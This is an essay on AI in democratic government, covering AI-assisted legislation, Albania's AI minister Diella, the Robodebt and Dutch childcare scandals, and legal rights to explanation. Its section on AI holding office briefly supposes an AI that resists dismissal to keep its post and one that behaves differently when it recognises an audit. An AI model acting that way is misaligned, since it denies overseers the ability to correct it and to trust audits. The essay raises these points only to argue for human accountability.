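Parliaments in countries such as Italy, Chile and Brazil use AI to transcribe debates, sort amendments or help staff with drafts. Transcription errors are fairly harmless, because anyone can compare the text with the recording. Sorting needs more care. Suppose members propose 3,000 amendments to the housing benefit law. Software can group similar ones so that the committee debates each group only once. But it could group an amendment saying that local offices "may" average a tenant's weekly pay with one saying that they "must", and only the second gives the tenant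 a right to averaging. A clerk therefore has to read the amendments in each group before the committee votes.

AI has more influence when it helps to write the law. Language models can find loopholes in a bill and write what Rymon calls "micro legislation", small changes to a text that alter how the law works. The same model could help a legislator with two assistants find a loophole that favours landlords, or help the landlords' lawyers write one. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, advises its members to keep people in control of such tools, but oversight of a draft only works if somebody understands every clause.

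### Team Mirai's manifesto

Team Mirai, a Japanese party that the AI engineer Takahiro Anno founded in 2025, uses AI when it decides what to propose. In its policy app, an AI interviewer explains a subject to voters, answers their questions, asks about their experience and sometimes challenges their opinions. It tells them how their views compare with the party's platform, and they can see whether the party adopts their suggestions. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It*, report that the party collected more than 38,000 questions and 6,000 suggestions this way before the general election of February 2026.

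Most large parties promised to cut the consumption tax. Team Mirai reviewed dozens of suggestions about the tax and decided to leave it unchanged, while offering families a child tax credit and lower social insurance contributions. It won nearly four million votes and 11 seats in the lower house with only 14 candidates. According to The Japan News' *Japan’s Team Mirai Secures 11 Seats in Its 1st Lower House Election* (2026), all 11 seats came from the vote for parties rather than local candidates. Anno thought his party might have attracted voters who saw no need for a tax cut.

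It is hard to tell how much the conversations changed the manifesto, because Sanders and Schneier, who are sympathetic to the party, don't report how many suggestions it adopted. Voters had spent about 8,000 hours with the AI interviewer since 2025, or seven seconds for each vote the party won, so few of its supporters can have used it for long. But unlike the organisers of a consultation, the party then had to stand for election on the result, and people who had never opened the app could vote against it.

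Anno told Asta Alares, in *Inversiones en IA e innovación, la receta para Japón*, that the party is neither right nor left. The party's interviewer may well help people with different politics talk to it. Still, keeping a sales tax and lowering insurance contributions helps some households more than others, and the party had to choose which to favour.

The party's proposals have had less success than its software. In autumn 2025 it made a policy agreement with the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) and voted for an extra budget. After the February election, the LDP had its own majority in the lower house and no longer needed Mirai's votes there, though the ruling coalition still lacked a majority in the upper house. In July, Anno was still asking the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, to reconsider a consumption tax cut, according to News On Japan's *AI Will Change the Way Countries Are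 Run, Says Mirai Leader*. But Anno told Sanders and Schneier that the LDP had agreed to use two of his party's tools. The LDP can use them without adopting any of Mirai's policies. Gikai summarises bills and answers questions about them, and Mirumae makes political finances easier to inspect.

### Digital twins of parties

Party members often disagree, but a party's press releases usually give a single position. In a later chapter of his thesis, Gudiño-Rosero tests whether AI can represent more of this disagreement. He and his colleagues built digital twins of six Swiss parties from the records of 138 lawmakers.

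For each lawmaker, a language model turned votes, speeches and party documents from 2003 to 2023 into a network that linked each document to the policies in it, the lawmaker's vote and the people affected. An AI agent then used the network to write that lawmaker's position on a new proposal, and the researchers tied this position to the lawmaker's actual vote. A mediator that worked much like the Habermas Machine drafted joint statements for the party, four at a time, and revised them over five rounds in response to the agents' ratings and comments.

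The researchers divided each party into factions of lawmakers who had voted alike. A statement covered a faction if the agents in it gave the statement an average rating of at least 3.75 out of 5. Suppose a party has four factions, and the AI's statements cover three of them while the press release covers two. The difference in coverage is then:

3/4 − 2/4 = 0.25

The researchers made this comparison for 12 proposals that went to a popular vote between 2024 and 2026, leaving out cases where they couldn't find a press release. They then repeated it with ratings based on what the same lawmakers had said about the proposals in parliament. The table shows how often the AI's statements clearly covered more factions than the press release.

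| Party | Ratings based on past records | Ratings based on speeches about the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 |
| FDP.The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 |

The ratings based on past records are biased towards the AI, because the mediator revised its statements to satisfy the same agents that judged them, while nobody had revised the press releases for those agents. The speech-based ratings are a more independent check, and the AI mostly keeps its advantage in them, except for the Liberals. The agents also seem to understand some parties better than others. Their ratings of press releases correlated at 0.68 with the speech-based ratings for the Social Democrats, but at only 0.22 for the right-wing Swiss People's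 Party. No real lawmakers rated any of the statements.

A statement that covers more factions isn't always more useful to voters. The Centre's press release on a proposed climate fund based its argument mainly on cost, and the AI's version added concerns about centralisation and local autonomy. The AI's version merged the arguments into one paragraph, so a reader couldn't tell which members held which view. Gudiño-Rosero suggests that future versions list the points on which lawmakers disagree.

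The same networks could also help citizens hold a party to account. A tenant could ask whether her representative's votes on housing benefit matched his speeches, then check the answer against the linked original records.

### Albania's AI minister

Diella began in 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the government's website for public services. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama made it a minister. He said it would manage and award all public tenders, the competitions for government contracts, and rid them of corruption. Reporter.gr's *Ράμα* noted at the time that the government had given no details of how people would oversee it.

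The decree that appointed Rama's government reportedly made him responsible for setting up and running Diella. If so, Diella is a minister in name, but its duties legally belong to the prime minister. It is still unclear who signs a contract after Diella has assessed the bids, or whether Diella has ever awarded one on its own.

A year later Rama described Diella's role more modestly. As Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports, he told the United Nations General Assembly that no machine has democratic legitimacy. He said every decision that affects the public must have behind it a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can answer for it. That is a good standard, but Albania has yet to show publicly how Diella's work on tenders meets it.

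Diella has also led to a lawsuit by Anila Bisha, the actress who provided its face and voice. She says she agreed to their use only on e-Albania. According to Newsit's *Αγωγή στον Ράμα κάνει η ηθοποιός πίσω από την ψηφιακή «υπουργό»*, she is suing the Council of Ministers, the prime minister, a private company and the state agency behind the project. Suing them makes sense because Diella itself cannot pay her compensation. The government calls the claim absurd. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) reports that a court in Tirana refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed the case to continue.

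The agency built Diella, Albania's AI minister, with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026). By Diella's first anniversary, the agency was under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegation is unproven, and it doesn't show that anyone tampered with Diella. But it exposes a weakness in the case for an incorruptible AI minister, because people still choose the rules the minister applies.

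Suppose two companies bid to renovate a school. Company A scores 90 out of 100 for price and 50 for experience, while company B scores 70 and 85. If price counts for 60 per cent of the total, B wins:

A: 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 50 = 74

B: 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 85 = 76

If price counts for 70 per cent, A wins by 78 to 74.5. An AI that never takes a bribe will faithfully apply whatever weights it is given, so anyone who wants A to win only has to influence the person who sets them.

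### AI candidates

Other people have tried to get AI into office through elections. Lechterman's *The Perfect Politician* mentions Alisa, a chatbot put forward against Vladimir Putin in 2018, and SAM, a similar project in New Zealand. Gudiño-Rosero notes that an "AI mayor" in the Japanese city of Tama received 4,013 votes in 2018 but only 516 in 2022. In 2024 Victor Miller stood for mayor of Cheyenne, Wyoming, and said that a chatbot called VIC would help him do the job. He was using ChatGPT, and OpenAI cut off his access for breaking its rules.

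These results contrast with opinion polls. In a 2021 survey that Lechterman cites, 51 per cent of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did 40 per cent of Americans and 31 per cent of Britons. Respondents may have been expressing annoyance with politicians more than a wish to be governed by software. The elections aren't a fair test either, because the candidates were simple chatbots and often publicity projects.

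### The argument against AI in office

The usual argument against giving AI public office has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An office-holder must have authorisation from the people whom its decisions bind.
2. An office-holder must be able to give reasons for its decisions.
3. An office-holder must be open to removal and sanction.
4. AI can't meet these conditions, so it shouldn't hold office.

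An argument based on the mistakes that present AI systems make would no longer hold once the systems improved. A harder test is an AI that reliably sets the rules for housing benefit, under a law passed by parliament, and that the prime minister can dismiss at any time.

Unlike the economist who secretly corrected the income limit, this AI would be authorised. Parliament can grant powers by law, and it already grants them to unelected bodies. But a developer can change a model without changing its name, so parliament would have to approve each new version to ensure that the system in use was the one it had authorised. It would also need a guarantee that the developer couldn't withdraw the system, as OpenAI did in Cheyenne.

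The AI could also give reasons. A fluent explanation may not describe what actually produced the decision, but ministers also conceal their motives. Auditors can test an AI's explanation in a way that a parliamentary committee can't test a minister's. If the AI's stated reason for lowering the income limit is that rents had fallen, auditors can run it again with higher rents and see whether the limit changes. The test is imperfect, because a system might behave differently when it can recognise an audit, but this premise doesn't rule out AI in principle.

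The requirement of removal and sanction is harder to meet. The prime minister can switch the AI off, which stops further bad decisions. But the threat of a sanction also deters bad decisions, because a minister who values her career has a reason to avoid a decision that would end it. An AI may have no such reason, and one that cared strongly about keeping its post would be more dangerous to dismiss. Defenders could reply, with Mansbridge, that threats matter less if voters choose a representative who already shares their goals. On this view, a reliable AI might not need the threat of punishment.

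But somebody, in this example the prime minister, has to keep checking that the AI is reliable, and that person does need a reason to do it well. Parliament would question her about the income limit, and voters could remove her if she kept a bad system in place. She would therefore be the office-holder for the purposes of accountability, and the AI would be a tool she had chosen, whatever its title. Her power to dismiss it would be little protection if she didn't understand its decisions well enough to defend them. She would also need the power to reverse one bad rule without switching off the whole system.

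The argument therefore succeeds against an AI holding office alone, but it doesn't show that a minister can never let AI make decisions for which she is accountable.

### Lechterman's analysis

Lechterman's first objection is that supporters of AI candidates underestimate the job. Besides answering questions and voting on bills, elected officials negotiate compromises, manage staff, sit on committees and meet people who want different things. He thinks a chatbot couldn't do this without human supervision, though he accepts that a more advanced AI agent might. This objection will probably weaken as agents improve.

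Lechterman then considers systems without politicians. In "data democracy", an idea from the writer Jamie Susskind, a central system would use people's travel, purchases and online activity to infer what they want. Lechterman replies that such data may reveal people's bad habits better than their values. Someone who orders takeaways every night may not want the state to subsidise them. The system would also count preferences based on ignorance or hatred, and leave out the public debate in which people might revise them.

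The most radical system Lechterman discusses is the "algocrat", an AI that would read everything ever digitised and govern by its own judgement of justice and the common good. He argues that if democracy is valuable only because it produces good results, people would have a moral duty to hand power to an algocrat that reliably produced better ones. Other philosophers value democracy because it treats citizens as equals. Lechterman doubts that this is a reason to reject rule by an algocrat, since the algocrat would not be a member of society ranked above everyone else.

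That last step is too quick, because people would have to build the algocrat, maintain it and decide when to repair it, which would give them power over their fellow citizens that nobody else had. The egalitarian objection fails only if the system needs no such people, or if everyone has equal control over them, which would require something very like democracy.

Lechterman gives self-determination as another reason against rule by an algocrat. An algocrat's laws might serve people's interests, but people couldn't see them as their own and might feel like strangers in their own society. He is unsure how much this should matter if an algocrat would greatly reduce injustice. The answer may depend on whether citizens can take power back. A parliament that delegates decisions to an AI for five years and can end the arrangement still has some claim to be the author of the resulting laws. Later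 generations have no such claim if nobody can reverse the decision to install an algocrat.

### Representatives as designers

Rymon expects AI to change what representatives do rather than replace them. As governments automate more decisions, he suggests, representatives may become "architects of automated decision frameworks". They would turn disputed ideas such as fairness into the numbers a system needs, then explain and answer for the results. In the school tender, a city council would debate whether price should make up 60 or 70 per cent of the score, and the software would score the bids.

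This prediction comes from a literature review and fits some decisions better than others. Automated systems need clear, stable objectives and similar cases to learn from. Tenders and benefit claims often provide both, but abortion law doesn't, because people disagree about what the law should achieve and adjusting the weights can't resolve that disagreement.

Even where the role fits, politicians may not want it. Legislators often agree on a word like "reasonable" because each side can read it differently. A system that requires a number would force them to settle the disagreement in public. Voters could more easily see what their representatives had chosen, but some compromises would collapse. Legislators could also leave the numbers to technical staff or contractors, and Rymon himself warns that whoever designs such systems gains political power. Representatives would be architects in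 his sense only if they could see how different settings would affect people and had to vote on the one they chose.

He also expects online deliberation to give representatives less freedom to interpret what the public wants, because they would have to justify departing from clearly expressed preferences. They would then act more like delegates, while also taking on design work that requires a trustee's judgement.

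### The European Parliament's resolution

The European Parliament has passed a resolution on AI in European institutions by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. The Brussels Times reports that members said AI should not replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions. They accepted that AI could help to prepare, simplify and evaluate laws under human oversight. They also proposed a small "AI observatory" to help parliamentary committees study the effects of AI laws and of AI on democracy.

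The resolution states a political position and doesn't create a binding ban. It would clearly count against a minister like Diella as Rama first announced it, with the power to award every tender itself. Its implications for ordinary ministers who rely heavily on AI are less clear. A minister who signs 300 AI recommendations in an afternoon hasn't allowed a purely automated decision, but she may be unable to tell a committee why any of them was right.

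## Who answers when AI shapes an official decision

When a minister approves AI recommendations that she can't explain, a parliamentary committee at least knows whom to summon. It is harder to know whom to question when software in a local office contributes to a decision about one person.

Suppose a tenant who earns 400 a week applies for housing benefit and encloses four weekly payslips. Her local office uses a private vendor's software, built on a language model from a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The software mistakes the payslips for monthly ones, so she appears to have declared 400 a month, while tax records show about 1,730. The software scores the risk that she has misstated her income at 0.91. The agency that runs the local offices has told caseworkers to refuse any claim that scores above 0.8 unless they find a good reason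 to approve it. Her caseworker, who has six minutes for each claim and can see the score but not the reasons for it, refuses the claim.

### Six contributors to one refusal

| | What it knew | What it could change | To whom it must explain | Sanction it faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | That the minister would settle the details | The law and the budget | Voters | Lost seats |
| Minister | That the agency used AI, and how much money it should save | The income rules, and whether the agency may use the software | Parliament | Criticism, resignation |
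| Agency | The 0.8 threshold, the time limit and the number of appeals | All of these, and the contract | The minister, courts, auditors, the ombudsman | Court orders, compensation from public funds, discipline for managers |
| Caseworker | The score and the tenant's file | This one decision | Managers | Discipline, dismissal |
| Vendor | How the software performed in tests | The software | The agency, under the contract | Lost payments, lost contract |
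| Model developer | How the model performs in general, but nothing about this tenant | The model | Its customers, and some regulators | Lost customers, and fines in some countries |

The vendor was best placed to find the mistake, but it owes an explanation only to the agency. The caseworker is the only person the tenant might meet, but knows little about the software. The minister must answer to parliament for the whole system, but may never hear of this claim.

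Several things can stop the tenant from getting an answer, and they need different remedies. One way to tell them apart is to ask whom a parliamentary committee would blame if it knew the whole truth about the decision to refuse her.

The committee might find that the vendor tested the software mainly on monthly payslips because the agency had supplied those, that the agency set a low threshold because the vendor had promised accurate scores, and that the minister cut caseworkers' time because the agency had assured her that the software worked. Each would have made a small, understandable mistake, and the committee would have to divide the blame among them. This is the problem of many hands. The committee's job would be easier if a named official had signed off the tests, the threshold and the time limit.

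The committee might instead find that nobody could have foreseen the mistake. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and sufficiently control it. When a machine learns from experience, its makers and users may be unable to do either. This leaves a responsibility gap, in which no person meets the usual conditions of blame for a harm.

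A routine test with weekly payslips would have exposed the problem in the tenant's case, so it isn't a good example of a gap. A gap would be more plausible if the vendor had tested 100,000 payslips of every common type and the model had still misread hers because of an unusual combination of layout and abbreviations. Even then, the agency chose to use a system whose mistakes it couldn't fully predict. It can owe her an explanation, a correction and the missing money without deserving blame, just as a manufacturer may have to pay for a defective product that it made carefully. Parliament can decide in advance who must answer and pay when nobody is at fault.

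Alternatively, an engineer at the vendor may have known about the payslip problem all along, but the contract treated test results as trade secrets. The committee could then easily assign blame once it had the documents. An agency can prevent this secrecy by refusing to buy software that courts and auditors are not allowed to examine.

Finally, the agency might tell the committee that the caseworker made the decision and should have read the payslips. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone, in a 2019 article of the same name. The term refers to the part of a car that crumples to protect the people inside. In the accidents Elish studied, including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, blame fell on human operators who had only limited control over the system, which protected the technology's reputation. A committee that knew all the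 facts would shift most of the blame from the caseworker to whoever set the six-minute limit and hid the reasons for the score.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to look for social security overpayments. The system took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the fortnights it covered and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the two didn't match and the person supplied no further evidence, the government demanded money.

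Suppose that a woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She truthfully reports no income while she is claiming. Her income for the year is A$19,500, so the system assumes that she earned A$750 in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, it calculates a debt of:

(750 − 150) × 0.5 × 13 = A$3,900

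Many people on benefits have casual or seasonal work, so averaging their income was predictably going to produce false debts. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court judge wrote that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was unreliable. The evidence showed that the Australian government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Some of the victims were already poor, and two mothers spoke in court about sons who had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

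The scheme survived for years despite many warnings. Government lawyers had advised before it began that it didn't comply with the law, but a departmental lawyer later agreed that unfavourable advice sometimes stayed in draft. Heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts solely from averages for almost three more years. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with strong powers to obtain evidence, examined why government lawyers, an appeals tribunal, the Ombudsman and the privacy regulator had not stopped the scheme. The tribunal could cancel one person's debt, but such decisions weren't regularly published, so other people with the same problem had little chance of learning about them.

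Taxpayers paid for the mistake. The government promised to cancel the invalid debts and refund what it had collected, and in November 2020 it agreed to pay another A$112 million to settle the victims' lawsuit, which the Federal Court approved in June 2021. The victims' lawyers appealed after the Royal Commission uncovered new evidence, and in June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million in compensation. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the lawyers expect to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, but people who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

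In *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved*, Garbutt-Young puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure matches the sum of the invalid debts and the two settlements, including legal and administrative costs. If she reached it this way, about A$1 billion of it is money the government never collected and had no right to. The refunds and settlements alone come to about A$1.4 billion.

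The consequences for individuals were much smaller. The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, failed in his ministerial responsibility by not asking obvious questions about its legality, according to The Daily Aus' *‘Crude and cruel’*. The commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which in March 2026 cleared four of them, including Morrison, and found that two former officials, Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. According to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, Withnell misled colleagues preparing the cabinet proposal in 2015, and Wilson misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The investigators didn't refer either of them to prosecutors, because much of what the two had admitted isn't admissible in a criminal trial. A separate disciplinary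 process led to fines and demotions but no dismissals.

Concealment did at least as much damage in Robodebt as the number of people involved. In 2021 the judge saw little evidence that anyone had known the scheme was unlawful, and thought a blunder more likely than a conspiracy. Two years later, an inquiry that could compel witnesses and documents gave a much worse account. Courts and committees can judge only the evidence they see, and officials had misled the people whose job was to check them.

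### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim a benefit that covers part of their childcare costs, and must pay the rest themselves. From 2005 to 2019, the tax administration wrongly accused tens of thousands of them of fraud, or made them repay large sums over small mistakes. If a mother received €12,000 in benefits but failed to pay €500 of her own share, the tax administration would demand the whole €12,000 back, rather than €500 or a proportion of the benefit.

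A tougher campaign against fraud in 2013 made matters worse. A special team investigated whole childcare agencies and treated their clients as suspects. In one case, officials classified 317 clients of an agency in Eindhoven as fraudsters, although repeated checks had found no evidence of fraud. Almost all of them had dual citizenship. The team assumed, without figures to support it, that 80 per cent of the parents it investigated were guilty. Parents whom officials labelled grossly negligent couldn't use the standard repayment plan, which would have written off any debt left after two years.

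The tax administration also used a self-learning model to score benefit applications for risk, and staff checked the applications with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that these staff received no explanation of the scores. The Dutch data protection authority concluded that the administration's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, and fined it €2.75 million, which also came from taxpayers because the administration is a public body.

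Other institutions shared responsibility for the scandal with the tax office. Parliament had passed a benefits law in 2005 without a hardship clause, and later demanded stricter action against fraud. Ministers told parliament that the law left them no choice. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld demands for full repayment for years. In 2017 the National Ombudsman criticised the Eindhoven case in an August report, and Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax administration, warned that it was acting wrongly, but policy didn't change. The Council of State reversed its position in October 2019.

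The whole cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, two months before an election. This was a heavier political sanction than any Australian minister faced, but Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party came first in the election and he led the next cabinet. Palmen later became the minister in charge of compensating the parents.

About 69,000 parents applied for redress. The government told the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, that it had paid more than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, and that recognised victims received about €40,400 on average, with a minimum of €30,000. Dividing the total by the average gives roughly 42,000 victims, well above the early estimate of 26,000. In July 2026 a minister had to answer parliament's questions about reports that some parents had received too much, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026).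 A generous minimum payment spares parents from having to prove every loss, but it also pays some people more than they lost.

### Failures without advanced AI

Robodebt's calculation was simple arithmetic. The Dutch risk model was more complicated, but it only selected people for checks. The ruinous repayment demands came from a harsh reading of the law and from officials who treated groups of parents as guilty. Neither case had much of a responsibility gap, because the harm was predictable and several people predicted it. More accurate AI wouldn't by itself protect people from an unlawful policy or from officials who ignore warnings.

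Advanced AI could, however, make such a failure harder to find. A volunteer lawyer with a calculator could show that Robodebt had treated a woman's income wrongly. To show that a learned model had made a mistake, the lawyer might need access to the software, its test results and thousands of other claims. An AI system could also give each claimant a different and plausible explanation, which would make it harder for them to notice that the same error had affected them all.

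AI could also have helped to stop both scandals. Analysing appeals and complaints with a model could have shown early on that thousands of people with irregular incomes were disputing their debts for the same reason. But Australian officials already knew about the complaints, and they needed a reason to care more about the errors than about the expected savings.

### The choice of goals in a model

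Software can also treat people unfairly when it makes no mistakes at all. Austria's public employment service, the AMS, developed a system to predict which job seekers would find work. Allhutter and colleagues (2020) examined it in *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria*. One published version added up points for a person's characteristics to get a total, z, and converted this into a probability of finding work in the short term:

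p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

A man under 30 in the model's baseline category had a total of 0.10, which gave him a 52 per cent chance. The model subtracted 0.14 for being a woman, a further 0.15 if she had caring duties, and 0.70 for being 50 or older. If nothing else differed, a woman under 30 with caring duties had a total of −0.19 and a 45 per cent chance, while a woman aged 50 or older with caring duties had a 29 per cent chance.

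The AMS planned to sort people into three groups. Those with more than a 66 per cent chance of finding work within months needed little help. Those with less than a 25 per cent chance of finding it within two years would get less expensive support from outside organisations. The AMS wanted to concentrate its costly programmes, such as training, on the people in between.

The head of the AMS defended the system by saying that it described discrimination in the labour market and didn't cause it. He may have been right about the predictions, but a prediction that a woman will struggle to find work could equally be a reason to give her more help. Concentrating on the middle group meant choosing whom the state should help first, and that choice could not be derived from data about past job seekers.

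The model also didn't predict how much each person would benefit from training, which the AMS needed to know to use training efficiently. Suppose a course would raise one man's chance of finding work from 60 to 65 per cent, and one woman's from 15 to 30 per cent. The woman would gain three times as much, but the system would direct the course to the man because it was based only on their chances without the course. Even with a prediction of benefit, somebody would have had to decide whether to help the people who would gain most or the people in greatest need.

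A caseworker can't correct a choice of goal like this by checking whether a score is accurate. A job seeker who appeals may learn that the AMS had her age and qualifications right, but she would need to reach the people who chose the goal to challenge it.

### Whether human reviewers can catch mistakes

Governments often respond to these dangers by requiring human oversight, meaning that a person can review, correct or stop what an AI system does. Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people usually can't do what the policies expect of them. They defer to bad advice, override good advice, and often can't judge which is which. He also thinks the policies do harm, because the promise of human review makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems and then blame front-line staff for the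 results.

Figures from Poland support his worry. The country once used software to sort unemployed people into three categories, which officials could override. According to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, officials did so in 0.58 per cent of cases. That could mean the software was very good or that officials rarely questioned it. But if it was wrong about even 5 per cent of people, officials would have corrected at most about one error in nine.

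The experimental evidence is more mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments with Dutch participants, which found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. In one, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. A similar experiment with 1,345 civil servants, held soon after the childcare scandal, didn't find this pattern. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. This is encouraging, but that alertness may fade.

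In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025) asked 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from AI. The professionals followed a discriminatory system as readily as one designed to be fair. Their review didn't remove the discrimination, and some added biases of their own.

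Reviewers do better when they have independent information. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied an American county where staff used risk scores to help decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced some wrong scores. Staff didn't know about it, but they were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong. They could judge each case without the score because they had details of the report and could look up the family's records.

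The tenant's caseworker could have done the same by opening her payslips, but would have needed the time. A caseworker who spends six minutes on each claim gets through 70 in a seven-hour day. At 15 minutes each, that falls to 28, and the agency needs two and a half times as many caseworkers. Proper review may therefore use up the savings the agency bought the software to make. An agency that can't afford proper review shouldn't count on its caseworkers to catch the software's errors.

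*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the design made them think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the AI's. Participants liked these designs less, so an agency that chooses software by staff preference may choose a version that makes staff more likely to follow wrong advice.

An agency can also measure whether review works, for example by slipping 100 claims with known errors into caseworkers' queues every month and counting how many they catch. Catching 80 would show that the review is useful, while catching only 10 would be evidence that it is mostly a formality and that the agency should fix the software or stop using it. Managers would have to use the results to judge the process, not to punish individual caseworkers, or the test would create another moral crumple zone.

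Green wants governments to go further and show, before they use a system, that it is suitable and that any human oversight works. The public should then be able to examine the evidence and reject the system. This would move the burden of proof from the caseworker to the agency.

### Legal rights to explanation and challenge

If the tenant lives in the European Union, she has some legal protection. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to avoid decisions based "solely" on automated processing if these have legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for decisions that a contract requires, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that legislation authorises with suitable safeguards. Under the first two, she can give her side, contest the decision and demand that a person intervene. A benefits agency would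 normally rely on the third, so her protection would depend on the safeguards in that legislation.

The word "solely" seemed to let agencies avoid the rule by adding a caseworker who approved whatever the software recommended. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023. A lender had turned down a German woman after receiving her credit score from SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

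Two weeks later, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied this reasoning to the AMS system. In 2020 the data protection authority had ordered the AMS to stop using it, but a lower court had overturned the order because counsellors would make the final decisions. The higher court sent the case back because the lower court hadn't established how far the score would determine what counsellors did. Under this approach, the tenant's refusal could count as automated even though a caseworker signed it. To show that, she would need evidence of how caseworkers treat scores above 0.8, and only the agency has it.

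A second European ruling concerns what the explanation must contain. A mobile phone company refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about €10 a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit too poor. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a clear and concise explanation of how Dun & Bradstreet had actually used her data to reach that result. Giving her a mathematical formula wouldn't be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be. If Dun & Bradstreet claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

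A good explanation of this kind for the tenant would be: "We treated your payslips as monthly. If we had treated them as weekly, your risk score would have been 0.12 and we would have approved your claim." She doesn't need to understand language models to see the mistake. A statement that the software had considered her income, employment history and tax records would be true but wouldn't help her find it.

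The EU's AI Act classes systems that help decide who gets essential public benefits as high-risk, which adds duties for the public bodies that use them. An agency must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, keep records of the system's operation, tell people when it uses the system on them, and assess in advance how it could affect their fundamental rights. These duties address some of Green's concerns, but they don't set a minimum time for reviewing each claim or require the agency to show that its reviewers catch errors.

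The duties don't apply yet. The EU postponed them in July 2026, and those for benefit systems now begin on 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring systems they were already using into compliance. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It is in a different chapter of the Act and was originally due to apply from August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are among those the EU postponed, so the tenant may not be able to rely on it before December 2027 either. Until then, her best route is the GDPR.

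### Explained but still imposed

Suppose the agency corrects its mistake and processes the tenant's claim again. This time it refuses the claim because her income is slightly above the limit. The explanation is accurate and she understands it, but she still can't pay her rent, and nobody has asked her whether the limit is fair. Critics of explanation rights could say that the agency treated her more politely this time but still imposed the decision on her.

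Explaining a decision doesn't give anyone the authority to make it. The economist who secretly changed the income limit had no such authority, however well she could have explained her reasoning. But governments often impose decisions on people who disagree with them, and did so long before AI. The important questions are whether the tenant can challenge the decision and whether someone she can help remove from office is responsible for the rule behind it.

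To challenge the first refusal, the tenant needs a reason for it and an official or judge who can look at the evidence afresh and reverse the decision. She also needs to be able to live in the meantime. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government generally stop collecting a debt while someone is disputing it. Many Australians couldn't afford to wait for an answer, or no longer had payslips from years before.

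Individual appeals also leave most errors uncorrected. Suppose the software wrongly refuses 100,000 people, 10 per cent of them appeal, and 90 per cent of those appeals succeed. The agency corrects 9,000 decisions and leaves 91,000 wrong. If a successful appeal obliged the agency to look for the same error in other claims, one tenant's appeal could help all of them. The commission's proposals to publish tribunal decisions and the rules inside automated systems may therefore matter more than a better letter to each claimant. The commission also proposed a body with the power to audit automated decisions, which wouldn't have to wait for a complaint.

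Appeals can't help with the second refusal, because the agency applied the limit correctly. The tenant is objecting to a political choice, like the AMS's choice to concentrate on the middle group. A minister should therefore have to present the system's goal, main thresholds and expected error rates to parliament, and defend them in her own name. She couldn't then claim that the software had made the choice, and the tenant's association would know whom to campaign against.

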